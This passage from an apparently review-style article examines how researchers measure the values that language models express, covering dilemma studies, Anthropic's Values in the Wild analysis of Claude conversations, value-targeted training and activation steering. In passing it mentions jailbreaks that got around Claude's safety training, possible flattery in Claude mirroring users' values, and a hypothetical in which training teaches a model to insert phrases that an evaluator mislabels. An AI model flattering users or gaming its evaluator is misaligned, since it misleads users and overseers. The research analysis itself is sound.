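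The relative priority of most values changed from the questionnaire to the dilemmas. Averaged over the ten models, conformity fell by 0.99 points, universalism by 0.53 and power by 0.38, while tradition rose by 0.78, self-direction by 0.65 and benevolence by 0.64. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2 if each had moved at random. Tradition and benevolence rose in all ten models, and labelling noise would not produce shifts that consistent.

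The two tasks pose different questions, so the shifts don't necessarily mean that the models contradicted themselves. The questionnaire prompt tells the model to compare a described person's values with the guidelines it was trained to follow, while the dilemma prompt asks what somebody else should do. A model could consistently follow rules itself without urging other people to obey them, and its conformity score would then be lower on the dilemmas than on the questionnaire.

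The scores also depend on which values the researchers paired. Hedonism is paired only with conformity and tradition, and power only with universalism and benevolence, so their scores are not directly comparable in a ranking of all ten values. GPT-4o scored only the two values in each pair, so the scores leave out any third value that a response used to settle the dilemma.

When the researchers added urgency and demanded an immediate choice, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47. These shifts look like a real effect of context, and three levels of urgency produced similar shifts in Qwen3-Max, the only model tested this way. Results for other values are harder to interpret. Tradition, which had risen between the questionnaire and the ordinary dilemmas, fell by 0.54 under pressure, while conformity, which had fallen, rose by 0.33. Both comparisons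 use the same scores from the ordinary dilemmas, so if something about those dilemmas made tradition look too high, tradition would appear to rise in the first comparison and fall in the second.

Models also changed their answers readily when given a role. The researchers asked them to answer as a supporter of one value, then as a supporter of its rival. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the similarity score was highest for the supporter, lower for a neutral prompt and lowest for the rival. The average difference between the two roles was 2.46 points on the six-point scale. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were told to treat one value as supreme, they ranked it first every time, even when it was power, which they normally ranked ninth and tenth. These results show that labels on role-played text describe the role, but not that models lack default priorities.

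The researchers also looked for values that resist such redirection. They told models that critics think a value can hinder social progress or cause harm, and asked for an analysis. Responses about universalism and self-direction stayed neutral or positive on average in all ten models, while those about tradition, conformity, power and three other values turned negative. The researchers call universalism and self-direction "comparatively protected". But it is easier to argue that tradition hinders social progress than that universalism does, so the responses may reflect how plausible each criticism was rather than any commitment to the value. The test would be fairer if the criticisms of each value were equally strong.

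### Looking for something stable

Response length is a simpler change of context, because the topic can stay the same. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five small model families, each before and after training to follow instructions or match human preferences. In the short task, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, the choice is whether Emma should disclose her health status, with honesty, courage and empathy among the values on one side, and independence and privacy on the other. The 301 values come from the dilemma dataset.

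A choice between sets of values doesn't show which value determined it, so Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. Each value has an estimated strength and an uncertainty. The strength of a set is the sum of the strengths of its values, and each choice updates the estimates for the values in both sets. A value ends up with a high rating if it is repeatedly in the chosen set, alongside different values.

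In the long task, a model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma and put the arguments for its preferred values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared on average. The correlation between the short and long profiles was weak. Profiles from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the profile from five. Later training somewhat improved the match between short and long profiles.

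These results could come from unstable values, but there are other explanations. The short task uses the dataset's value labels and the long task uses GPT-4o's, so the two profiles would differ somewhat even for a perfectly consistent model. The long task also requires the model to follow an instruction about order, which is difficult for a model that wasn't trained to follow instructions. Finally, the labels record whether a value is relevant to a text, but not whether the text supports or opposes it. In one long answer by a Qwen model, an argument labelled with avoiding conflict mostly explains why avoiding conflict would undermine respect and trust.

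Nair and Wang also had each model write ten long answers to the same question, at a temperature of 0.9, and correlated the resulting profiles. This makes their study more useful than a single comparison of short and long answers, because it shows how much a profile varies when the task stays the same. Random error lowers the correlation between two measures according to a standard formula:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

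If the short profile had a reliability of 0.6 and the long one 0.5, the two tasks would correlate at only √0.30, or about 0.55, even if they measured exactly the same preferences. A researcher should therefore compare the observed correlation with this ceiling rather than with 1. Most models gave significantly consistent long answers, so their profiles contain more than noise. OLMo-7B's answers were inconsistent even within the long task, as one would expect of a model with no stable order of values. The models were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and automation.

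Inconsistency can also appear within a single questionnaire. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire covering the 19 values of Schwartz's later theory, 300 times for each type of prompt. They mapped the correlations between values and compared the map with one from 53,472 people. The misfit to the human map ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with a basic prompt. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt added an instruction such as "answer as a person that is" protective of nature. Each model received 19 such instructions, one for each value.

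The poor fit under the basic prompt is weak evidence that models lack values. The human map comes from differences between people, but the basic prompt produced 300 almost identical sets of answers. One person who completed the questionnaire 300 times wouldn't produce Schwartz's circle either, because the correlations would mostly reflect careless mistakes. The good fit under the other prompts shows that the models have learned which values go together in people. When the instruction named one value, they scored its neighbours high and its opposites low. A model could do this without having any priorities of its own.

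More troublingly, the models given the basic prompt also answered inconsistently on items that measure the same value. Those items share a questionnaire and a prompt, so neither a labeller nor a change of context can easily explain the inconsistency. However, the models are old, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

The strongest claim of stability comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs, and placed each item in 625 contexts. These combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. To turn the answers into a value vector, they calculated, for each value i,

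vᵢ = Σ_q w_qi × Σ_a P(a | q) × φᵢ(a).

P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to item q, φᵢ(a) turns the answer into a number for value i, and w_qi is +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the item supports, opposes or is unrelated to the value. The method needs no labeller for the responses, but it depends on the signs given to the items. If an item counts +1 for conformity and −1 for self-direction, the weights create some of the conflict between the two values, as a labeller's rules can in GPV.

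Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a stable core of values, and that context shifts their answers around it. In their tests, pressure from social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values. Universalism and benevolence barely changed, while power, stimulation and hedonism changed most. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country in the survey. Stability differed a good deal between models, though. The measure of spread was between 0.06 and 0.22 for most models, including 0.15 for GPT-5, but 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6.

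The comparison with countries is a weak test of stability. It compares one model's answers in different contexts with the answers of thousands of different people, and any single person would also vary less than a country. A better comparison would have individual people answer the same items in many of the 625 contexts. Because every context uses the same survey items, a stable profile may also partly reflect a tendency to choose respectable answers. The comparison doesn't test whether the profile would reappear in labelled advice.

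### The comparison with people

People also fail to act on the values they state. Shen and colleagues take the term "value-action gap" from research on this failure. Much of that research concerns environmental behaviour, including a study of recycling among students in Hong Kong. Such a gap does not prove that models have no values, since people have values and show the same gap.

This is a good reply to the claim that any mismatch rules out real values. Schwartz's theory predicts some mismatches, because most actions involve several values at once. A person who values both security and stimulation may take a risky job and still care about security.

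The reply explains the mismatches in models less convincingly. People often fail to act on their values because acting is expensive or inconvenient, or because others disapprove. A model choosing between two written actions faces none of these obstacles. The closest human equivalent of Shen and colleagues' test would be agreeing with a value and then ticking one of two boxes, and people might do that quite consistently. Researchers could find out by giving people both tasks and calculating the same kappa. Models may have other obstacles, such as training that encourages warnings or balanced answers whatever the topic, but researchers would need to demonstrate these too.

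Psychologists can treat people's values as real despite the gap between stated values and choices because differences between people persist to some extent across situations. Someone who values security more than a friend does may still take risks, but should take fewer than the friend in similar circumstances. Models can be tested in the same way, by checking whether differences between them persist across tasks. Suppose model A scores 0.8 for security on a questionnaire and 0.4 in its advice, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.2. Each model has a gap of 0.4, but A scores 0.2 higher than B in both tasks, so the profiles still capture a stable difference between them.

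### Designs that can separate the explanations

A single comparison between two tasks can't show why their results differ. Researchers need to repeat the tasks, vary them in a controlled way, or examine individual mismatches.

In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 24 models write short cases that either followed or violated a principle, such as physical safety, and later judge their own cases without seeing the original instructions. The later judgement matched the intended label 99.8% of the time for GPT-5.1, but only 71.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct. Mismatches don't necessarily show that a model applies a principle differently when it writes and when it judges. Reviewers examined 200 of them without knowing which model produced them, and found that in 82% the model had failed to write the kind of case it was asked for. Only 15% came from a wrong later judgement, and most of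 the rest were ambiguous.

These percentages describe only the sampled mismatches, and the labels have only two options, far fewer than a value vector. Researchers could still apply Wu and colleagues' method to value profiles. Reviewers could read a few hundred responses that conflict with a model's stated values and decide whether the label is wrong, the response omits the value, or the response opposes it. Reviewing a sample from the advice study this way would show how much of its gap consists of omissions.

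Other designs test different predictions:

| Design | If the labeller is at fault | If priorities depend on context | If there is no stable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People relabel the mismatched responses | Many mismatches disappear | Mismatches remain | Mismatches remain |
| New prompts of the same type | Profiles may agree, because the errors repeat | Profiles agree | Profiles disagree |
| One feature of the situation changes, across many new scenarios | The shift changes or disappears with another labeller | The shift recurs in the same direction | No consistent shift |
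| Several models do several tasks | The order of the models changes with the labeller | The order changes in predictable ways | The order changes unpredictably |

New prompts are better than exact repeats for testing stability. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, even if a small change in wording would reverse it.

The last design in the table can also measure how much each explanation contributes. Write the security score of model m in task t and scenario s as

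score = overall average + model effect + task effect + (model × task) effect + remainder.

If the model effect is large, some models' responses express more support for security than others' in every task, as in the example of A and B. The task effect covers shifts common to all models, such as the rise in security under pressure. A large model × task effect means that a change of task affects models differently, for instance if A scores higher on security in the questionnaire but B scores higher in the advice. The remainder includes random labelling errors and variation in a model's answers between scenarios. Researchers can estimate how much of each part comes from the labelling by running the analysis with two labellers and with human labels for a sample.

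*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* gave ten models the same questionnaire and the same dilemmas, with and without pressure. Its main results describe shifts that most of the models share, but the same scores could provide a first test of whether the models that rate security highest on the questionnaire also favour it most in the dilemmas.

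## Value labels on real conversations

Most value vectors describe answers to prompts that researchers wrote to bring out values, such as FULCRA's adversarial questions. People using a chatbot at work ask for other things, such as a shorter product title or a plan for a new application. Labelling these conversations shows what users encounter, but the researcher doesn't control the questions.

The largest study of this kind is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude. The researchers used language models to identify the values in hundreds of thousands of Claude conversations, without giving the models a list to choose from. They define a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence a response. They present the results as a description of Claude's responses and make no claim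 about the model's internal workings.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

The researchers randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the responses in 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the conversations into four levels by how much subjective judgement they required. A question about a chemical formula is at the first level, debugging a function at the second, planning a trip to Italy at the third, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian at the fourth. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the top two levels.

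Claude 3.5 Sonnet then extracted three things from each conversation:

- **The assistant's values**, each in one to four words. These could be implicit. If a user complained about a mismatched job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".
- **The user's values**, but only those the user stated directly, partly to protect privacy.
- **The response type**, meaning whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values.

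No human read these conversations. The system removed private details and discarded any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values are missing from the results.

This process produced 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for users. To organise the assistant's values, a program converted the labels into embeddings and grouped similar ones. Haiku proposed broader categories and merged duplicates. The program then assigned each label to a category and renamed the category to fit its members. Repeating these steps gave 266 categories, then 26, then five. The researchers reviewed every category and rewrote unclear or inaccurate names.

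| Top-level category | Share of the assistant's value labels (%) | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4 | efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2 | logical consistency, analytical precision |
| Social | 21.4 | respect, community, relationships |
| Protective | 13.9 | safety, ethics, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1 | growth, autonomy, self-expression |

Claude's responses had four value labels on average, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five account for almost a quarter of all labels, while three-quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. A few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", pointed to possible jailbreaks, in which users had got around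 Claude's safety training. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

### Support, reframing and resistance

Claude mostly went along with users' values. The second column of figures below leaves out conversations in which the user expressed none.

| Response to the user's values | All subjective conversations (%) | Conversations with user values (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
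| Strong support | 28.2 | 43.9 |
| Mild support | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Reframing | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Mild resistance | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Strong resistance | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| No user values | 35.7 | – |

Huang and colleagues say the first column covers conversations where users expressed values, but its first six figures total only 64.3%, so they must be shares of the whole subjective sample. When users did express values, Claude therefore supported those values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time.

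Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit content. The labels for those users included "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and Claude's included "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention". Reframing was more common in conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, Claude would acknowledge a user's wish for self-improvement and respond with emotional validation.

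These figures depend on how the prompts define a value. The response-type prompt found user values in 64.3% of conversations because it included values that users strongly implied, while the prompt for directly stated values found them in 45.1%. The frequencies of Claude's own values change even more. Professionalism fell from 22.9% to 0.9% and helpfulness from 23.4% to 2.5% when the researchers asked only for values that Claude stated explicitly and told the labeller to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism. Intellectual honesty, at 2.6%, was then more common than either.

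Claude stated at least one value in 91.4% of the conversations with strong resistance, compared with 36.9% of those without user values. The researchers suggest that resistance may reveal Claude's priorities more clearly. Refusals also usually include a reason, which gives the labeller more explicit material.

### How people checked the labels

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning was sound. They approved 98.8% of the outputs for Claude's values (79 of 80), 93.8% for users' values and 90.0% for response types.

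Approval is an easier standard than independent agreement, as it was with the psychologists who accepted 95% of GPT-4o-mini's labels. Few reviewers would reject "helpfulness" as a label for a helpful answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other. Conversations submitted as feedback may also be unusual.

The reviewers had the most trouble with response types, especially telling mild from strong support. The labeller also tended to label responses as strong support when a user asked for persuasive writing, such as a social-media post, because the task was to express the user's values forcefully. The combined figure for support is therefore more reliable than the split between strong and mild.

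### Placing transparency among the ten values

Labellers with a fixed list of values, such as the one Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4, can report only those values. Labellers with an open vocabulary can also record qualities of the work itself, which seem to matter in other conversations too. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) derived nine core values from exchanges with a career-counselling chatbot, including truthfulness, clarity, coherence and attentiveness. Several of the nine have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten values.

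Huang and colleagues report that every one of Schwartz's values has an equivalent in their taxonomy. Stimulation, for example, corresponds to categories for intellectual curiosity and for playfulness. Going in the other direction is harder. Transparency, Claude's third most common value, could belong to several basic values depending on what the response does, as these constructed examples show:

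| What the response does | Plausible basic value |
|---|---|
| Admits a mistake in its earlier advice | Benevolence, which includes honesty |
| Sets out its reasoning so that the user can decide alone | Self-direction |
| Warns that it is unsure whether two medicines are safe together | Security |
| Adds a disclosure that advertising rules require | Conformity |
| Urges a city to publish how it allocates housing | Universalism |
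| Comments its code so that others can follow it | Achievement, or none |

A researcher can't tell from the word "transparency" alone which row applies. Some studies still convert free labels this way. *SOLAR* (2025) had GPT-4o name the values in people's comments and then map them to the most relevant of Schwartz's dimensions. If a researcher did this with Claude's labels and always mapped transparency to benevolence, up to 17.4% of conversations would gain a benevolence label that might be wrong. Choosing self-direction instead would move the same conversations to a different part of the circle. Mapping whole responses rather than labels would avoid some of these errors, because the labeller could see what the transparency was for.

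Thoroughness and professionalism raise the problem already seen in FULCRA. A labeller has to either count them as achievement or leave them out, which loses much of what distinguishes one assistant's responses from another's.

### The cost of an open vocabulary

Free labels are harder to count because several names can describe nearly the same thing. Among users' values, authenticity came first at 3.8%, followed by efficiency at 2.6% and clarity at 2.2%. But "clear communication" (1.4%) and "simplicity" (1.3%) were separate labels from "clarity". If no conversation had more than one of these three labels, merging them would give a total of 4.9% and put clarity first.

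The result therefore depends on how the values are grouped. The 2025 study used a program to group the 3,307 values into 266 categories, and Anthropic's researchers later sorted the same values by hand into 339. The open labels also record only the values Claude expresses. A value vector can use a negative score to show that a response opposes power, but in the open labels that opposition has to appear as some other value, such as "ethical boundaries".

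Researchers who want to compare models usually turn the open vocabulary into a fixed list. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has a labeller choose up to five values from the taxonomy's second tier for each model's explanation in a moral debate. The paper warns that the taxonomy's values come from chats with one model family. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) has a model rewrite each category as a short definition of a disposition, for use in other experiments.

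A fairer comparison also requires every model to answer the same questions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios in which two values compete, gave them to twelve models, and found systematic differences in priorities between model families. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used 43,960 of that study's questions, covering 3,302 values drawn from Claude's real conversations, to rank each model's values. The rankings sometimes predicted how models behaved on new questions, but not consistently. Both studies use values drawn from real conversations, but they test models on generated scenarios rather than real user requests.

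### What counts as value-laden

The share of conversations that involve values depends mostly on the filter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests in English from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to find requests for advice and rate how central each of 19 values was. Only 92 requests were for advice, and 23 of these involved a value conflict, which is a quarter of the advice requests but 0.23% of the whole sample. The filter for the Claude study kept 44% of its sample.

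The two figures are compatible because the filters use different criteria. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ignored conflicts in other tasks or later in a conversation, and describe their estimate as conservative. It is generous in one respect, since they counted a conflict whenever two central values came from different higher-order groups, even neighbouring ones on the circle. The Claude filter, by contrast, keeps many requests that most people wouldn't associate with values. When Huang and colleagues tried their prompts on a few WildChat conversations, the filter accepted one in which a user wanted shorter titles for artificial cakes and vegetables. The labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". A sample full of such tasks will produce a profile dominated by competence, although the same model would have a different profile on a sample of personal advice.

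Researchers who build test questions from chat logs make a similar choice. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) starts from tasks in WildChat and another collection, PRISM, but keeps only those that are both common and likely to require value-sensitive reasoning. Its questions are therefore realistic but not typical of the collections as a whole.

### How users shape the profile

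Users influence the labels. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% where it strongly resisted them. The researchers leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or a sign of flattery. It also makes it harder to tell whose values the labels describe. If a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" guides the text, but the label probably does not describe Claude.

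Users also determine the mix of tasks. In the main sample, Claude strongly supported the user's values in 40.2% of creative-writing conversations and 12.5% of software conversations. Suppose two models have these same rates for each task, but one model's conversations are 20% creative writing and 80% software, and the other's are the reverse. The first model will show strong support in 18% of its conversations and the second in 35%.

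This affects the study's comparison of Claude models. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, seemed both more supportive and more resistant than the others, but its users asked for more academic papers and fiction. The researchers therefore compared the models within two kinds of task:

| Response and task | Main sample (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 28.2 | 28.4 | 43.8 |
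| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| Strong support, software | 12.5 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The paper concludes that Opus remains more "values-laden" after controlling for task. That holds for support in creative writing, but Opus resisted users slightly less often than the other models in both tasks, even though it resisted about three times as often overall. The overall gap must come from other tasks, or from Opus's users making more of the requests that any Claude model would resist.

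### Newer models and 20 languages

Anthropic's researchers tried to control for users more thoroughly in a follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally among three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced the list to four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution. They adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and user values.

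None of the axes closely matches either of Schwartz's two oppositions, and some of the poles aren't really opposites. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation. Transparency is also hard to place, because it is among the strongest values at both the rigour end of one axis and the candour end of another.

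Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations, and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. This gap of 0.38 is easy to see in a large sample but hard to notice in a single conversation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. People asking for feedback on the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian might therefore get different impressions of its quality.

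The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. The adjustments account only for what the labels record, so if Opus attracts users who write longer or more technical requests, some of that difference may remain in its profile. Because the sample gives every language equal weight, its averages don't describe Claude's typical traffic.

Anthropic argues that the profiles reflect something real because they match how users and staff describe the models, for example Sonnet 4.6 as warm. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, since Anthropic had already described its models in similar terms. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, including those for its own conversations. The researchers tested for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule it out completely.

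The earlier study has the same weakness, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly labelled its own responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be quick to find helpfulness, but say it may also understand the principles behind the responses better. Relabelling the conversations with another developer's model could test whether the choice of labeller affects the results, but outsiders can't do this because the conversations are private. Anthropic has published the taxonomy, the value frequencies and the prompts, so other researchers can apply the same method to public logs such as WildChat and measure how much the labels depend on the labeller. This wouldn't show whether Claude's published percentages are right.

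## Experiments that change a model's value vector

The profiles discussed so far describe text that models had already written, so they can't show whether a model that often expresses security prioritises safety or just has a habit of adding warnings. Some researchers therefore retrain a model with a value vector as the goal, or alter its internal activity while it writes, and then check which values its responses express.

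### Training towards a target

BaseAlign, the training method that Yao and colleagues built around FULCRA's evaluator, starts from a target vector E. The model answers a prompt p with a response r, the evaluator turns the response into a vector v, and the reward is the negative distance between the two:

R(p, r) = −dist(v, E).

A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in this way on 15,328 adversarial prompts. Their main target was +1 for achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and 0 for the other five values.

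The distance measure named in the paper is Hamming distance, which counts the entries in which two vectors differ. Under this rule, FULCRA's warning about hitmen would get a reward of −2, because it lacks achievement and universalism. The price list would get −4 for its four wrong entries. A one-line refusal with ten zeros would get −5, less than the price list, because Hamming distance penalises ignoring a value as much as opposing it. Adding up the absolute differences would instead put the refusal (−5) just above the price list (−6). The researchers must have used a variant of Hamming distance, since their evaluator outputs decimals such as 0.9974, which almost never equal the target exactly. Under either rule, the training favours refusals that mention law and danger over bare ones.

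In one published example, a user wants ideas for staging an injury to sue a property owner. The original model suggests tripping over a loose brick. The trained model refuses, calls such scams illegal and dangerous, and warns of serious consequences. The evaluator's security score rises from −0.99 to 1.00. Its universalism score stays near 0, although the target is 1, because the subject has little to do with universalism.

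For comparison, the researchers trained Alpaca-7B with standard preference learning, in which a reward model learns from labels that mark the less harmful of two responses. One version used the same responses as BaseAlign's evaluator, and another used five times as much data. GPT-4 judged 300 items and people judged 100. BaseAlign produced more harmless responses than preference learning on the same amount of data, and lost less helpfulness. It did about as well as preference learning on five times the data.

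"Equal data" here means equal numbers of responses. Each response gave BaseAlign's evaluator ten value labels, but gave the other reward model only half of one preference pair. BaseAlign's target also included achievement, which in FULCRA is mostly assigned for completing a task, while the preference labels covered only harmlessness. That difference alone could explain the smaller loss of helpfulness. Yao and colleagues instead attribute the smaller loss to basic values being more fundamental than specific risks, but this comparison can't show that.

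The judgements are not fully independent of the reward either. GPT-4 produced most of the labels used to build the reward, and both the reward and the judging instructions, which people also followed, favour safe responses that add helpful information. The human judgements are still the best evidence that the training made a difference readers would notice. But with 100 items, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so BaseAlign may have been noticeably better or worse than preference learning on five times the data.

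### Evaluating with the labeller that gave the reward

The researchers also trained models towards five other targets and measured how far the responses were from each target before and after:

| Target | Alpaca-7B | After BaseAlign | Fall (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.001 | 0.512 | 49 |
| Benevolence | 0.832 | 0.794 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 3.298 | 2.243 | 32 |
| France | 3.384 | 2.519 | 26 |
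| Netherlands | 3.169 | 2.408 | 24 |

The evaluator that supplied the reward also measured these distances. The training algorithm searches for responses that this evaluator scores as close to the target, so a fall in distance shows that the algorithm worked, but not that another labeller or a person would see the same change.

Training can make an evaluator's errors more common. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives +1 for security to any response that contains a stock phrase, and 5% of a model's responses contain it. The error barely affects the model's profile. But training rewards the phrase every time it appears, so the model may learn to put it in 60% of its responses. The evaluator's labels would then show a large rise in security, most of it false. Accuracy figures from before training no longer apply, because training has selected for responses the evaluator mislabels.

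The evaluator was least accurate on benevolence, and the training hardly moved the benevolence score. Yao and colleagues don't explain this small change, and it doesn't show whether the evaluator measured the larger changes accurately. A better check would be to have people label responses from before and after the training in random order, without knowing which were which.

### A country's average as a target for one response

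The country targets come from the European Social Survey, which includes a 21-item questionnaire about values. Yao and colleagues converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged them by country. The British target includes 0.65 for benevolence, 0.48 for self-direction, 0.44 for security and −0.24 for power.

These numbers mean something different from the evaluator's labels. The negative British figure for power corresponds to a lukewarm average rating of about 2.9 out of 6, whereas a negative label means that a text opposes power. A 0 is the middle of the survey's scale, but in FULCRA it means that a text has nothing to do with the value. A person has priorities among all ten values even while discussing smoke alarms, but good advice about smoke alarms doesn't need to express self-direction at 0.48.

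It is also hard for a single response to match such a target. If the labels are −1, 0 or +1 and the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the response closest to the British target supports benevolence and universalism, scores 0 on every other value, and has a distance of 2.56. BaseAlign reached 2.243, so either the evaluator gave in-between scores or the researchers measured distance in another way. Rewarding in-between scores would be odd because of how the evaluator produces them. Training minimised the evaluator's squared error on labels of −1, 0 and +1, so it tends to output about 0.5 when 0 and +1 seem equally likely. A model could therefore approach the British target for self-direction by writing responses whose stance on that value is unclear.

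The targets are also close together. By the same measure, the British and Dutch targets are 0.93 apart and the French and Dutch targets 1.24, while every trained model stayed more than 2.2 from its own target. The falls in distance therefore don't show that the model trained on British averages became more British than Dutch. Training on the Dutch target did raise security much less than training on the French one, which is consistent with the Dutch target putting self-direction above security and the French target doing the reverse. Comparing every trained model with every target would show how specific the changes are.

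A country's average also hides disagreement among its people, just as an average label hides disagreement between readers. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* describes agreement within countries as substantial but notes that cultural communities are not homogeneous.

Other designs match the target to the task more closely. *DVMap* (2026) trains a model to answer value questions as a particular demographic group does, so the survey answer and the model's answer concern the same question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh select two values for each request instead of pushing every response towards a whole profile. Training also fixes the profile, as *Model vs. User* (2026) points out, so a developer who wants a different profile has to retrain the model. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that act while the model is writing.

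### Directions inside the network

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that adding some of that direction to the activations, which is called steering, makes the concept more prominent in the output.

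Papers often call such a direction a value vector, but it differs from the value vectors that labellers assign. A labeller's vector describes a text with ten numbers, one per value. An internal direction has thousands of numbers, relates to a single value, and belongs to one layer of one model. A researcher who finds a direction for security inside a model still doesn't know what label the model's responses would get.

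Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, describe a method called ConVA that finds and adds these directions:

1. GPT-4o writes 100 short texts that express a value. It then rewrites each one so that the character acts against the value in the same setting.
2. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from the model's activations. Its weights, w, give the direction v = w/‖w‖.
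3. When a user sends a prompt, a separate value detector, called the gate, checks whether the prompt bears on the value. If it doesn't, the model runs unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the program adds the smallest multiple of v that raises the classifier's probability to a chosen threshold, P₀.

For activations e and the classifier's constant b, that multiple is

ε = (logit(P₀) − wᵀe − b) / ‖w‖.

Suppose the classifier's score, wᵀe + b, is −1, which means a probability of 27%. If P₀ is 0.95, the score must rise by 3.94 to reach 2.94, the logit of P₀. If ‖w‖ is 2, the program adds 3.94/2 = 1.97 units of v. It repeats this at every layer where the classifier is accurate, except the last five layers, where changes made the text less fluent.

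The first step uses matched texts so that the direction does not also represent differences in topic. When GPT-4o wrote the two sets separately, words such as "digital" and "financial" were common only in the texts supporting security, so the direction partly represented those topics. The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words, compared with 17 after matching.

Three people judged answers from Llama-2-7B to 100 dilemmas, ten for each value:

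| Method | Answers that prioritise the value (%) | Fluent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that assigns the value to the model | 30, 40, 43 | 100, 100, 99 |
| An earlier steering method | 49, 52, 47 | 86, 86, 85 |
| ConVA | 79, 87, 83 | 100, 99, 100 |

The judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, and GPT-4o matched their majority view on 94% of the answers. As with ValEval's annotators, judging one named value at a time probably made agreement easier.

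An answer counts as a success if it leans towards the value. The unsteered model often lists pros and cons, which counts as a failure, so some of ConVA's success may come from making the model take a side. It would help to know how often the steered answers also seemed to prioritise other values.

ConVA also did best in GPT-4o's ratings on newer models, including five Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Its average improvement over the best alternative ranged from 14% to 41%, although power remained harder to control than most values. Making the additions everywhere, without the gate, reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the gate, accuracy was 45.5%.

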